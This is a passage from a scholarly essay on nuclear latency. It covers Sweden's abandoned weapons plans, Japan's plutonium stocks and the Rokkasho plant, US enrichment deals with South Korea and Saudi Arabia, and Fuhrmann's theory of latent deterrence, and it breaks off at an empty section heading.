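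His clearest example began in September 1959, when FOA asked AB Atomenergi to study how to produce weapons-grade plutonium. In 1960 the company delivered several reports with detailed proposals for plants, staffing and costs. A country might need to understand how a bomb works to shelter people from one, but it doesn't need cost estimates for its own plutonium factory. On this point, Jonter is more persuasive than Forssberg, who did not examine the wording of the 1960 directive in detail.

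Jonter considers two defenses of FOA. It may have been acting for the Supreme Commander, whom the directive did not bind, or the directive may have prohibited new research while allowing FOA to assemble information from research it had already done. He replies that if either is right, the restrictions had little practical effect, because the same people could do the same work under a different heading. He concludes that the government introduced the term largely to escape criticism. Anders Fröman, a former FOA researcher who helped Jonter declassify the files, disagreed with this part of his analysis.

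From the 1962–63 budget year, the government left the prohibition out of its instructions to FOA. Forssberg thought this was because the ban was hard to reconcile with freedom of action. Jonter suspects that ministers also wanted to avoid asking parliament for wider powers while opposition to the bomb was growing, but he concedes that the files do not show what the ministers were thinking.

Later accounts are blunter. Jonter writes in his 2019 article that protection research was in practice a "cover" for preparations that would let Sweden move quickly to weapons design. Persbo, in Arms Control Wonk, calls the research a systematic offensive program and says that Erlander reportedly assured the Supreme Commander that it included work on the weapon itself. But Persbo draws mostly on a Swedish radio documentary and warns that important papers remain secret or may never have existed.

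The label seems to have been a cover for some of the work and an accurate description of the rest. Research on blast, radiation and the kinds of weapon an enemy might use would have been sensible for a neutral country with no interest in a bomb, though FOA inevitably learned something about design from it. The plutonium factory studies could not be justified as protection. But the label also limited what the military could do. A group of planners complained in 1962 that they could study some design questions only partially under the protection program, and the chiefs of staff complained in 1965 that freedom of action was too vague to plan around. They would have had little reason to complain if the restrictions had been only for show.

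### How close Sweden came

Successive Swedish studies estimated when the country could have its first weapon. The table gives the estimates that Jonter found in the files.

| Year of study | Estimate for a first weapon | Approximate wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1948 | About eight years, probably longer | 8 years or more |
| 1955 | Eight to ten years, perhaps two fewer with a greater effort | 6 to 10 years |
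| 1958 | A prototype in 1966, if work began by mid-1959 | 8 years |
| 1962 | 1972, or a few years earlier if Sweden quickly secured heavy water | Up to 10 years |
| 1965 | Five and a half years after a decision | 5.5 years |

Swedish scientists learned a great deal over these seventeen years, yet the expected wait for a first weapon hardly fell until the end. The early estimates were partly guesswork, and later researchers found difficulties that earlier ones had missed. The weapons plans also depended on the civilian reactors, which ran late. In 1962, planners put the date of the first weapon six years later than their colleagues had in 1958.

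Estimates differ on when Sweden became latent. Meyer dated its latent capacity to 1957, relying on a dissertation that used only open sources. Jonter prefers 1955, when FOA concluded that it could make a weapon if it had the plutonium. He judges that Sweden had an advanced capability by the mid-1960s, which in Meyer's scheme means it could have produced a first weapon within two years. *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968* (Jonter 2010) gives the looser figure of "within a few years".

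The two-year estimate looks optimistic. Sweden had no reprocessing plant, and the Supreme Commander's staff had estimated in 1961 that building one would take four years. It also lacked enough heavy water free of foreign inspection. The defense staff's 1965 estimate was five and a half years, although that was for a program to produce a hundred weapons rather than a single hurried device. Larsson's figure of six months is even harder to believe. Sweden was never a threshold state as Levite and Dalton define it, which means being no more than about six months from a bomb. But it did have a trained workforce, working reactors and detailed plans, which would have shortened the work considerably.

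Whether Sweden had a weapons program is just as debatable. Jonter wrote in 2001 that it did not, because no government ever decided to produce weapons, but in 2019 he wrote that Sweden formally abandoned its nuclear weapons program in 1968. He was using a looser definition by then, though the facts had not changed. This difference in definitions helps explain why Jo and Gartzke classify Sweden differently from Singh and Way.

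### Why the plans ended

In 1962, the planners who complained about the research restrictions also recommended that Sweden acquire the capability gradually. It would make every preparation that did not commit it to a bomb, and make the final decision only when it could produce weapons fairly quickly. If an international agreement banned nuclear weapons, the planners wanted Sweden to stop and destroy the plants. Otherwise, they wanted it to arm itself with about a hundred tactical weapons, for use on or near the battlefield.

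Public opinion had already begun to turn against a bomb. In polls that Jonter cites, support for acquiring nuclear weapons fell from 40 percent of Swedes in 1957 to 17 percent in 1965, while opposition rose from 36 percent to 69 percent. An opposition campaign that began in 1958 with a petition from 21 authors, academics and church leaders drew supporters from several parties. Erlander, too, had begun to have doubts in 1957, and in 1961 he told his foreign minister, Östen Undén, that nuclear weapons would make Sweden more vulnerable. According to *Small Swedish Earthquake* (Brown, 1985), Undén had argued that a bomb would make the country a target in the first days of a war.

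Cost mattered too, though perhaps less than some accounts suggest. Cole (1996), in *Atomic Bombast*, argues that Sweden could not afford a welfare state, strong conventional forces and nuclear weapons all at once. The 1962 planners had thought it could. They estimated that a hundred weapons and the means to deliver them would cost between 1.1 and 2 billion kronor, or about 5 percent of the defense budget if Sweden spread the work over ten years and 2.7 percent over fifteen. Even if their figures were too low, the program was not obviously unaffordable.

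The harder problem was deciding which service would pay. The army and navy expected the air force to receive most of the nuclear money, and the air force worried that a bomb would take funds from its new fighter aircraft. By 1965, the Supreme Commander was no longer asking for nuclear weapons. He called the matter political and requested only money for research.

American policy made the technical plan much harder to carry out. In 1960, the US National Security Council decided to try to prevent Sweden from acquiring nuclear weapons. The United States also cut the price of enriched uranium, which made Swedish natural uranium and heavy water look expensive. Swedish officials suspected a political motive. In January 1963, the researcher Jan Rydberg asked Glenn Seaborg, head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, whether there was one. Seaborg denied it and asked whether Sweden was planning a bomb.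 Rydberg said Sweden had no such program, but its protection research would be useful if it ever wanted one. Jonter left the motive for the price cut open in 2001, but in his 2019 article he says that Washington lowered the price to limit the spread of weapons.

Whatever the motive, the low price separated the civilian program from the military one. Marviken was the planners' preferred source of plutonium, but its builders now intended to start it on American fuel, which would bring American inspectors. By 1965, the civilian industry was developing without regard to military needs. Ljunggren had proposed obtaining weapons plutonium as a by-product of generating power, but this was no longer possible, and Sweden would have to pay for a separate military reactor to get it.

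Many officers also came to believe that the United States would defend Sweden despite its neutrality. A 1960 National Security Council document said that the United States should be prepared to help if the Soviet bloc attacked Sweden alone. Jonter has found no evidence that Washington ever told the Swedish government this. The military command seems to have inferred that it would have help from a change in American attitudes. Cole (1994), in *Sweden Without the Bomb*, a RAND study, calls this reasoning "most astonishing". Persbo reports that some historians believe the two governments reached an understanding, but the papers that might confirm it are still secret. Belief in American protection probably made it easier to give up the bomb for officers and Conservatives, whom the peace movement was unlikely to persuade.

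The government's decisive refusal concerned a modest budget request. In 1965, the defense staff wanted to extend freedom of action to construction planning and a stockpile of heavy water and uranium, at a cost of about 50 million kronor. FOA applied for 6 million kronor for research to support the new approach. In its 1966 budget, the government granted half that sum but directed it to other defense research, and parliament agreed. Jonter treats this as the practical end of the plans, because without the preparations Sweden could no longer produce a weapon in a reasonable time at a reasonable price.

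The Non-Proliferation Treaty therefore confirmed the outcome more than it caused it. In 1968, parliament passed a defense bill stating that nuclear weapons were not in Sweden's interest. The government signed the treaty that August and ratified it in January 1970. The negotiations may have mattered more than the treaty itself, because Sweden had been an active member of the disarmament committee in Geneva since 1962 and would have found it awkward to build a bomb while serving on it.

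Of these causes, domestic opposition and the loss of the civilian link probably mattered most, and they reinforced each other. While the reactors served both civilian and military purposes, a government could keep the option of a bomb open without asking anyone to vote for one. Once they no longer served both, it had to request money for plainly military preparations when the public opposed a bomb by four to one.

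### What Sweden dismantled and what it kept

FOA moved staff and equipment from nuclear weapons work to materials research from 1968 onward. It closed its plutonium laboratory at Ursvik, near Stockholm, and had decontaminated the rooms by mid-1972. AB Atomenergi had bought land on the west coast for a reprocessing plant but never built the plant. FOA poured its last few kilograms of heavy water down the drain and kept small quantities of nuclear material for protection research, some of it until 1986.

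Sweden kept much of its nuclear expertise. FOA continued to study how to protect people and equipment, and many of its specialists became advisers on disarmament. Sigvard Eklund, who had led an early study of a Swedish bomb, ran the IAEA for twenty years. Cole describes Sweden's choice as "more of a moratorium than an eternal ban", since the country could still build a weapon if its leaders wanted one. Sweden still had the scientific knowledge, but the treaty and the loss of specialized facilities meant that a weapon would take longer to build and be harder to hide.

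Sweden has since joined NATO, and it will take part in the alliance's annual nuclear exercise in October 2026 with Gripen fighters and personnel, according to the government announcement *Sverige deltar i Steadfast Noon* (Regeringskansliet, 2026). Maressa (2026) reports in *Nordiske lande fastholder ønske tom at være fri for atomvåben* that the Nordic countries still want their region to be free of nuclear weapons, but that French and American plans to spread their own weapons more widely in Europe are putting that goal under pressure. Both developments concern allied weapons and do not reopen the question of whether Sweden should build its own.

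### What postponement did

Erlander's delay gave both sides time, and the bomb's opponents made better use of it. They won over the public and much of his party, while supporters waited for civilian reactors that were late and then turned out to be the wrong kind. A vote on the bomb might have gone either way in 1956, but ten years later its supporters could not even get money for preparations.

The option also needed upkeep, so ministers could end it by declining one request for money, without voting on whether Sweden should have a bomb. FOA's researchers understood what such a refusal meant well before the formal renunciation in 1968. Foreign observers had less information, and American intelligence judged until 1964 that Sweden was on its way to a weapon, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The Blue and Yellow Bomb (part 2)* (2009). By then, Erlander had privately opposed one for about three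 years.

Sweden's experience does not show that delay usually leads to restraint. Opponents of the bomb could organize freely, military officers thought a superpower would protect Sweden, and the power industry found a cheaper fuel that happened to be unsuitable for weapons. The delay might have ended differently if the industry had built the plants a bomb would need, as Japan's did.

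## Is Japan hedging, or does it simply have a large nuclear industry?

Japan has built most of what Sweden only planned. It enriches uranium, owns tons of separated plutonium and has spent more than thirty years building a reprocessing plant at Rokkasho. Samuels and Schoff (2013), in *Japan's Nuclear Hedge*, call Japan the only country without nuclear weapons that has the full range of fuel-cycle technology, and they regard this as a deliberate hedge. Others think Japan has a large and inflexible energy program that would help it build a bomb but does not exist for that purpose.

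### The plutonium and the centrifuges

At the end of 2025, Japan owned about 44.4 tons of separated plutonium, according to *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (Cabinet Office, 2026). Most of it is in Britain and France, which reprocessed spent fuel for Japanese power companies. The last column of the table divides each amount by 8 kilograms, the IAEA's estimate of the plutonium needed for a first bomb.

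| Location | Plutonium (tons) | Equivalent in bombs |
|---|---|---|
| Reprocessing sites in Japan | 3.8 | 470 |
| Fuel fabrication plant in Japan | 3.9 | 490 |
| Japanese power reactors, as unused fuel | 1.7 | 210 |
| Japanese fast reactors and research sites | 0.5 | 65 |
| Britain | 21.7 | 2,700 |
| France | 12.8 | 1,600 |

Japan could not turn all this plutonium into weapons quickly. Britain and France would have to hand over the part they hold. Most of the plutonium in Japan is mixed with uranium, either in reactor fuel or in powder for making it, so chemists would have to separate it again. About a third of the domestic stock consists of isotopes that make a weapon harder to design. The US Department of Energy has reported that such plutonium could still make reliable weapons, but Samuels and Schoff expect that using it would take Japan longer.

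Japan separated no plutonium in 2025 and used none as fuel. Its domestic stock still grew from 8.6 to 9.9 tons because fuel arrived from France for the Takahama power station. The total, including plutonium held abroad, has hardly changed since the end of 2011, when it was 44.3 tons. Japan's stated principle is to hold no plutonium without a specific purpose, and since 2018 its policy has been to reduce the stock. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026) nevertheless expects the total to be up to 45.0 tons by March 2029. If the Rokkasho reprocessing plant opens, the first plutonium it produces will need about four years to reach a power station as fuel.

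Japan reports its plutonium holdings publicly, and in June 2026 the IAEA concluded that all of the country's nuclear material had remained in peaceful use. Matsukubo complains in *Japan's Separated Plutonium Inventory* that the government has published less detail since its figures for 2022, which merged the holdings of two operators. But even the shortened accounts record changes as small as a few kilograms. This openness makes a hidden weapons program less likely, but it does not rule out hedging, because an option can influence other governments only if they know about it.

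Rokkasho also has a separate uranium enrichment plant, which opened in 1992. Its operator, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited, stopped production in 2017 when the uranium market was weak and resumed it in 2023. Nuclear News' *Japan gets new U for enrichment* (2025) puts the plant's capacity at 112,500 separative work units a year, with 450,000 planned by 2028. A separative work unit measures the effort that enrichment takes. Making enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb from natural uranium takes roughly 5,000 units, so the present plant could in principle supply about twenty bombs a year, and the enlarged one about ninety. The company would first have to rearrange its centrifuges while under IAEA inspection. Even so, Samuels and Schoff think Japan would be more likely to use enriched uranium for a bomb than plutonium from its power reactors.

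### Twenty-seven delays

Japan Nuclear Fuel began building the Rokkasho reprocessing plant in 1993 and planned to finish in 1997. By May 2026, the company had postponed completion 27 times, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026). Test runs began in 2006 but stopped for about three and a half years because of trouble with the furnace that seals radioactive waste in glass. Japan tightened its safety standards after the 2011 Fukushima accident, and the plant had to go through a long new review. International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant delayed until at least 2027* (2024) attributes the latest postponement largely to the model of the ground beneath the plant that the company needs for its earthquake design.

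The current deadline is March 2027. Aomori's governor, whose prefecture includes Rokkasho, has said the plant "will definitely be delayed" again, and that is probably right. The target had not changed in June, according to Kansai Electric Power's *使用済燃料対策ロードマップの進捗状況に関する福井県へのご報告* (2026), a progress report to Fukui, the prefecture where the company runs its reactors. But the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *日本原燃株式会社 設工認申請の対応状況に係る審議結果* (2026) shows that in September the regulator was still telling Japan Nuclear Fuel to prepare its revised application and explain its plans for inspecting the plant.

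If the plant opens, it will make Japan's plutonium stock much harder to control. *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2026) gives the company's schedule as 0.6 tons of plutonium in the year to March 2028, rising to 3.2 tons by the year to March 2031. *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, 25 years behind schedule, delayed again* (Takubo and von Hippel, 2023) puts the plant's full capacity at 6.6 tons a year, which is enough for about 800 bombs.

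Japan currently has no large plant that can separate plutonium, because its older one at Tokai is being decommissioned and the opening of a new one has been delayed by nearly thirty years. The delay is weak evidence for either explanation. A government determined to have its own supply would hardly have tolerated it, but Japan already has more plutonium than any plausible arsenal would need, so a hedging government would have little reason to hurry.

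### How long a bomb would take

Japan also has rockets that could help it develop missiles. Its engineers have worked on solid-fuel rockets since the 1950s. Solid fuel suits missiles because crews can store it in the rocket and launch at short notice. The M-V rocket could carry 1.8 tons into space, but the government retired it in 2006 to save money, over the objections of some members of parliament who wanted to keep the technology for its military potential. A smaller solid-fuel rocket, Epsilon, first flew in 2013. These rockets launch satellites, whereas a missile would also need a warhead that could survive re-entry and hit a target. Japan's space agency had experimented with re-entry since at least 1994, and in 2011 it carried out a controlled re-entry of a larger rocket's upper stage.

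The gaps are mostly in weaponization and in the military organization around a weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Japan's Nuclear Future* lists gaps in bomb-design expertise, reliable delivery vehicles, intelligence work to protect and conceal the weapons, and test sites. Samuels and Schoff add a command system and experience working plutonium metal. They also note that Japanese scientists excel in several relevant fields, including shaped explosives and the behavior of metals under shock. These fields have many civilian uses, and they find a wide gulf between the researchers and Japan's defense planners.

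Published estimates of how soon Japan could have a bomb range from six months or less to at least ten years. Much of the disagreement arises because analysts mean different things by a bomb. A single crude device would need fissile material, a workable design and a team to assemble it. A deterrent that could survive a first strike might need submarines, which Japan would have to design or adapt, and trained crews. The estimates also depend on whether Japan would use the plutonium it has or enrich new uranium, and on whether it would insist on a test.

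A secret study that the government requested in 2006 estimated that trial production of a miniaturized warhead was at least three to five years away. This estimate is more useful than most because it specifies the type of weapon. It also suggests that Japan was then well short of the nuclear threshold as Levite and Dalton define it, unless a much cruder device would have been enough.

### What officials wrote

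From early on, some Japanese leaders wanted to keep the option of building a bomb. In 1957, Prime Minister Nobusuke Kishi had his legal advisers declare that the constitution allowed nuclear weapons for self-defense. In 1959, the Foreign Ministry warned against ruling them out. The ministry stated its position most directly in a 1969 policy study, writing that Japan would "keep the economic and technical potential for the production of nuclear weapons" whether or not it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Japan signed the treaty in 1970 but did not ratify it until 1976, after the United States had given it much more freedom to reprocess nuclear fuel.

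In 1971, Takuya Kubo, a senior official at the Defense Agency, explained how such an option could be useful. He thought nuclear weapons would do little for Japan, a small, crowded country that would lose more than it gained in any nuclear exchange. But he wanted Japan to be able to "develop considerable nuclear armament capability at any time", because the United States would then worry about proliferation and keep protecting Japan. His idea differs from latent deterrence, in which a country uses its ability to build a bomb to discourage an enemy from attacking, because he wanted to influence an ally.

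The secret feasibility studies are weaker evidence of hedging than they might seem, because a government can study an option in order to reject it. Prime Minister Eisaku Sato's government commissioned one in the late 1960s that became public in 1994. It covered the technical, economic and diplomatic sides of a Japanese bomb and advised against building one, because American protection was sufficient, Japan's dense cities were vulnerable and a weapons program would isolate the country. The Defense Agency reportedly reviewed the question in 1995 and also advised against a bomb. These studies seem to have helped Japan decide against building one.

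The link between nuclear power and weapons came up again after Fukushima, when Japan considered giving up its reactors. Satoshi Morimoto, who was defense minister in 2012, argued that nuclear power provided a "latent deterrent". Shigeru Ishiba, a former defense minister who later became prime minister, said commercial reactors would let Japan produce a warhead quickly. Both men saw military value in the industry, but neither the Defense Ministry nor the Foreign Ministry built or runs it.

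### Hymans and the veto players

Hymans (2011) argues in *Veto Players, Nuclear Energy, and Nonproliferation* that what looks like hedging may result from old decisions that nobody can now reverse. A veto player is a person or institution that must agree before a policy can change. The more veto players there are, the harder it is to change direction, whether toward a bomb or away from plutonium. Leaders must still want a bomb before a country builds one, but in Hymans's account their wishes are not enough.

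Japan's nuclear program began as something close to a weapons option. Yasuhiro Nakasone, the conservative politician who secured its first large budget in 1954, wanted nuclear policy under the prime minister's control. Hymans thinks Nakasone wanted at least to let a future prime minister decide quickly to build weapons, but does not claim to know whether Nakasone meant to build them. The law required the new Atomic Energy Commission to promote only peaceful uses, which Hymans describes as a concession to public opinion.

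Nakasone soon lost control of the plan. Matsutaro Shoriki, a newspaper owner who became the commission's first chairman, made private industry a full partner in 1956. Factions within the ruling party then bargained over who would chair the commission, so its chairmen did not owe their jobs to the prime minister. By the early 1960s the prime minister, the commission and the power industry could each block changes in policy. All three wanted a complete fuel cycle, but they disagreed about who should run it.

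They also disagreed about reactors. Shoriki chose a British design, Calder Hall, which could produce weapons-grade plutonium if operated in a certain way. The power companies had no interest in this and preferred American technology. When the British project ran into technical trouble, the companies allied with the trade ministry, which also wanted more electricity, and won. Every nuclear power plant Japan introduced after that used the American light-water design, which is less suitable for making bomb material. In 1967, the companies and the Finance Ministry opposed the commission's attempt to keep spent fuel, and the plutonium in it, under state ownership. The companies still own much of Japan's plutonium.

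Scholars have drawn different conclusions from a 1972 statement by Hiromi Arisawa, an original member of the commission. Arisawa said that people had repeatedly pressed the commission to allow basic research on making an atomic bomb. Samuels and Schoff quote this as a sign that Japan wanted to keep the option of building one. Hymans includes Arisawa's next remark, that he always refused, and treats it as proof that the commission had a veto. Both readings are fair, but the refusal matters more for judging what the program did.

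India's prime minister has far more control than Japan's, according to a summary of Hymans's argument from Harvard's Belfer Center. In 1998, soon after taking office, Atal Bihari Vajpayee secretly decided to add nuclear weapons to India's arsenal. A Japanese prime minister would have needed the consent of the trade ministry, among others. Hymans concludes that a country with large plants and many veto players may be less likely to build a bomb than one with a small program and an unconstrained leader.

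### Why the fuel cycle continues

The government officially justifies reprocessing as a way to make better use of uranium and reduce the volume and toxicity of radioactive waste, according to the Japan Atomic Energy Commission's *White Paper on Nuclear Energy*. These were good reasons to try it in the 1960s, when Japan had little fuel of its own and expected breeder reactors to produce more plutonium than they consumed. Those reactors never became practical, so the original reasons don't fully explain why Japan still pursues reprocessing.

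Local bargains explain a good deal more. Jiji Press' *1,450 Tons of Spent Nuclear Fuel Newly Generated in Japan* (2026) reports that many reactors have filled 80 to 90 percent of their spent-fuel storage. Kansai Electric has promised Fukui Prefecture that it will move its spent fuel elsewhere, and its plan depends partly on Rokkasho. Aomori accepted fuel from other prefectures for reprocessing, not for permanent storage, and a 1998 agreement requires the fuel to be removed if the project fails. Japan has not chosen a final site for its most radioactive waste, as nuclear-news' *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026) notes. If the government canceled Rokkasho, reactors could soon have nowhere to put their spent fuel.

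The company building the plant also loses little by failing to finish it. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Rokkasho redux* (2024) explains that power companies pay an annual reprocessing fee whether or not the plant operates, and pass the cost on to their customers. The article also says the project lacks independent oversight. These arrangements could keep Rokkasho going for decades even if no official had ever thought about a bomb.

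### A hedge aimed at Washington

Samuels and Schoff take a position between these explanations. They accept that political and legal obstacles would make it extremely difficult for Japan to build a bomb, and in 2013 they did not expect it to do so soon. But they think Japanese leaders have deliberately kept the option open while relying on the United States. In their account, Japan hedges by repeatedly asking Washington to confirm that it would use nuclear weapons in Japan's defense, and by maintaining the foundations of a weapons program in case that protection fails.

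The first part is well documented. In 1965, after China's first nuclear test, Sato asked the United States to promise to use nuclear weapons against China if war broke out, and it did. Japanese leaders raised the subject again after later shocks, including North Korea's tests, and American officials responded with new promises. Kubo recommended this behavior, though any anxious ally might do the same.

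The second part is harder to establish. Samuels and Schoff show that officials valued the fuel cycle as an option, but they offer less evidence that this was why Japan kept it. A historian would need documents showing that ministers approved a plant, or refused to close one, because of its military value. Sweden's archives contain something close to this, a request from its defense institute to the civilian nuclear company for plans for a plutonium factory. The 1969 study and Kubo's memo set out aims but contain no decision to order or fund a plant.

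Japan has also made decisions that favored commercial or budgetary interests over the weapons option. It chose light-water reactors over a design better suited to weapons plutonium, retired the M-V rocket, and let its enrichment plant stand idle for nearly six years. It would be strong evidence for hedging if the government kept the Rokkasho plant going after the power companies and Aomori had agreed to abandon it and had somewhere else to send the fuel. That situation has never arisen, because the local bargains have remained in place.

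Hymans predicted in 2011, soon after the Fukushima accident, that Japan would find it hard either to build a bomb or to give up its nuclear program. Fifteen years later it has done neither, but a hedging government would also have kept the program without building a bomb. Levite's definition of hedging is so broad that Japan easily meets it, and therefore does not settle the question either. The evidence best fits the view that Japan's nuclear industry grew for reasons other than hedging and that officials later began using it as a hedge.

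### The three principles under Takaichi

In 1967, Sato announced that Japan would not possess nuclear weapons, make them or allow them into the country. Parliament endorsed these three non-nuclear principles in a resolution in 1971 but never made them law. Sato privately called them "nonsense", and for decades Japanese governments ignored the likelihood that visiting American ships carried nuclear weapons.

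The principles came under new pressure after Sanae Takaichi became prime minister in October 2025. In November, she declined to tell parliament whether the government's next security strategy would keep them unchanged. On 18 December, an unnamed official in the prime minister's office suggested that Japan should acquire nuclear weapons. The government said the next day that its policy had not changed. China's foreign ministry called the remark a sign that Japanese militarism was reviving, and in January 2026 two Chinese research institutes claimed that such statements were not merely personal views. The *Sankei Shimbun*, a conservative newspaper, had also expressed support for nuclear weapons.

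Relaxing the third principle would be very different from dropping the first two. If Japan let American nuclear weapons in, it would depend more openly on the United States and might have less reason to build its own. An anonymous official's remark is also weak evidence about the fuel cycle, although it suggests that officials can discuss nuclear weapons at less risk than in 1999, when a deputy defense minister had to resign after proposing a debate on them.

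### South Korea and Saudi Arabia

South Korea has 26 power reactors but lacks the freedom to enrich and reprocess that Japan gained decades ago. It sought advance American consent to do both during negotiations for the two countries' 2015 nuclear agreement, but did not get it. According to Kim (2026), *The U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is a Test Case*, the question reopened after President Trump approved a South Korean program for nuclear-powered submarines in October 2025. The submarines need enriched fuel, and American and South Korean officials discussed enrichment again in June 2026.

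Kim advises South Korea to stress its strong nonproliferation record and offer additional safeguards. But in 2004, South Korean officials admitted to the IAEA that government scientists had used lasers in 2000 to enrich a small amount of uranium to nearly weapons grade. The officials said the scientists had acted without authorization. If so, the scientists were exploring on their own, and the experiment was neither national hedging nor ordinary industrial growth.

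On 22 July 2026, the United States and Saudi Arabia signed a civil nuclear agreement that could allow enrichment on Saudi soil, depending on a two-year joint study. The next day, Trump said the agreement would take effect only if Saudi Arabia normalized relations with Israel by joining the Abraham Accords. Members of Congress had already warned that the deal could start an arms race in the Middle East, particularly while the United States was fighting to keep Iran from getting a bomb.

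In both cases, the United States is deciding whether to let another country become latent or more capable, and it is weighing submarines, alliances and relations with Israel as well as electricity. Japan's fuel cycle also depended on American consent. Latency in these countries therefore depends partly on a powerful ally's permission, regardless of their own industries' plans.

### Is latency proliferation?

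More countries may soon ask for enrichment plants to secure fuel for new reactors. Alvin Chew of Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) argues in *Nuclear Latency is Not Nuclear Proliferation* (RSIS, 2026) that this need not lead to more bombs. He points out that Argentina, Brazil, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan all enrich uranium, and he sees no intention to build weapons in any of them. He thinks it would be unfair to deny newcomers what Japan already has. He also thinks the IAEA should supplement its technical measurements with judgments about intent, drawing on intelligence and political analysis.

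Chew concedes part of the case against this. Some planned small reactors need uranium enriched to between 5 and 20 percent, more than ordinary reactors use. A country with a stock of this fuel could make bomb material much sooner, even if it had acquired the fuel only for its reactors.

Chew's proposal also relies on judging a country's intentions, which are the hardest thing to know. Scholars still disagree about Japan's after decades of inspections and the release of several internal papers, and inspectors would have less evidence in a country that was just starting its program. Intentions can also change faster than a country can dismantle its plants. Hymans's work suggests looking at who could stop a leader from changing course. By that test, Japan's record is poor evidence that enrichment would be safe in Saudi Arabia, where far fewer people could block a decision by the royal court.

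## Does stopping short of a bomb protect a state or invite attack?

Takuya Kubo wanted to use Japan's ability to build a bomb to keep the United States committed to Japan's defense, and Satoshi Morimoto thought that ability would deter Japan's enemies. Both men expected foreign governments to respond to weapons Japan had not built. A rival may respond by leaving the country alone, or by destroying its nuclear plants before it can build a bomb. Statistical studies disagree about whether latency makes a country safer. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, which seems to show that latency invites attack, but the case does not settle the question.

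### Three threats without a weapon

In March 1977, General Ivan Kukoč of Yugoslavia warned that his country would arm itself with nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it. Yugoslavia had reactors and a small reprocessing plant, but no bomb. Matthew Fuhrmann begins *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* with this threat. The chapter sets out the theory of his 2024 book, *Influence Without Arms*, and describes three ways a latent state might deter an attack.

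Kukoč was attempting what Fuhrmann calls deterrence by proliferation, in which a country threatens to build nuclear weapons but not necessarily to use them. Building them can punish an adversary, because a newly armed country is harder to invade or coerce, and leaders who provoke a rival into building a bomb may suffer politically at home.

In deterrence by delayed attack, a country threatens to assemble a bomb after a war starts and then use it. Fuhrmann gives Japan as an example. The US Defense Intelligence Agency judged in 1999 that Japan could have a crude device within a year, so China or North Korea might hesitate to start a long war with Japan.

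Deterrence by doubt depends on a rival being unsure whether a bomb already exists. Before the ground war against Iraq in 1991, the American commander, Norman Schwarzkopf, feared that Iraq might have one, but the coalition still launched the ground attack in February. Iraq had begun a crash program after invading Kuwait and hoped to have its first weapon by April.

### Why such threats are weak

A threat deters only if the country can carry it out, might actually do so, and will hold back if its rival does. Fuhrmann gives no formula, but his reasoning amounts to saying that latency deters an attack when

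(p₁ − p₀) × δᵗ × C > B

B is the rival's expected gain from attacking, minus its ordinary military losses. C is the harm the nuclear response would do to the rival, and t is the time before that harm occurs. The discount factor δ is below 1 because people mind a future loss less than an immediate one. p₁ is the probability that the rival suffers the harm if it attacks, and p₀ is the probability if it does not.

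Delay weakens the threat in several ways. It makes δᵗ smaller, especially in deterrence by proliferation, where the leader who provoked the bomb may have left office before it exists. Delay matters less when the threat is to use the bomb, because a nuclear strike would still be a catastrophe a year later. Delay also lowers p₁, because the attacker has time to stop the program or win the war first. Germany and the Soviet Union conquered Poland in little more than a month in 1939, probably faster than any non-nuclear country today could assemble a bomb. Some leaders may not think that far ahead and regard the country as non-nuclear.

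p₁ is also lower because building a bomb is expensive and may bring sanctions or drive away allies, so a rival can reasonably doubt that a country would do it over a minor quarrel. When Russian military aircraft briefly entered Japanese airspace in 2006, nobody had reason to expect Japan to build a bomb in response.

The most serious problem is preventive attack, a strike meant to stop a rival from gaining a capability. Fuhrmann and the political scientist Sarah Kreps found 18 cases between 1942 and 2000 in which governments seriously considered attacking an adversary's nuclear plants. If an attacker expects a strike to make the bomb less likely, p₁ falls below p₀ and the left side of the inequality becomes negative, so the nuclear program becomes a reason to attack. Menachem Begin, Israel's prime minister, reasoned this way when he ordered the 1981 strike that destroyed an Iraqi reactor.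 Some AI strategists have proposed, on similar grounds, threatening to sabotage rival AI projects.

### Plants, stakes and restraint

Fuhrmann thinks a country can reduce these problems but not remove them. To do so, it needs an enrichment or reprocessing plant that its rivals know about, and a dispute important enough to justify building a bomb. It also helps if rivals do not think the country will build one anyway, and this is essential for deterrence by proliferation.

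A plant that produces fissile material shortens the time a state would need to build a bomb. Countries have taken about ten years on average to produce significant quantities of the material, and only seven of the eighteen that pursued centrifuges succeeded. The plant also shows resolve, since few governments would accept the expense and foreign pressure unless they were serious about keeping the option of a bomb. In the early 1980s, Argentina and Belgium could have built a bomb in roughly the same time. Other governments worried about Argentina, which had an active program, but not about Belgium, which had closed its reprocessing plant.

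Fuhrmann also expected such plants to discourage preventive attack. By the time a country can enrich uranium or reprocess fuel, it usually has nuclear sites in many places, some perhaps secret or underground. Bombing a working plant could also spread radioactive material. He noted that preventive attacks have tended to come before nuclear sites begin operating.

Restraint affects p₀. Suppose a rival thinks an attack would make a country certain to build a bomb. Attacking adds only 10 percentage points to the chance of a bomb if the rival already puts it at 90 percent, but 90 points if the rival puts it at 10 percent. A country that seems determined to have the bomb therefore loses most of the deterrent effect of threatening to build one if attacked. Fuhrmann (2025), in *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons*, calls a program unrestrained when leaders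 have decided to develop the bomb, have made it a high national priority with broad domestic support, and do not intend to reverse course. A restrained program may include some flirtation with nuclear weapons, but not this commitment.

A drawback of restraint is that once a country convinces others it has no bomb, it can no longer benefit from their uncertainty. The table shows what Fuhrmann expects from a country that has the plants and faces high stakes.

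| Form of deterrence | Threat | With restraint | Without restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| By proliferation | To build a bomb | Possible | Unlikely |
| By delayed attack | To build a bomb and use it | Possible | Possible |
| By doubt | To use a bomb that may already exist | Unlikely | Possible |

Instability, meaning preventive attack or an arms race, is unlikely in the third column and possible in the fourth. Fuhrmann expects the benefits to be small and inconsistent even in the best conditions.

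### What Fuhrmann's tests found

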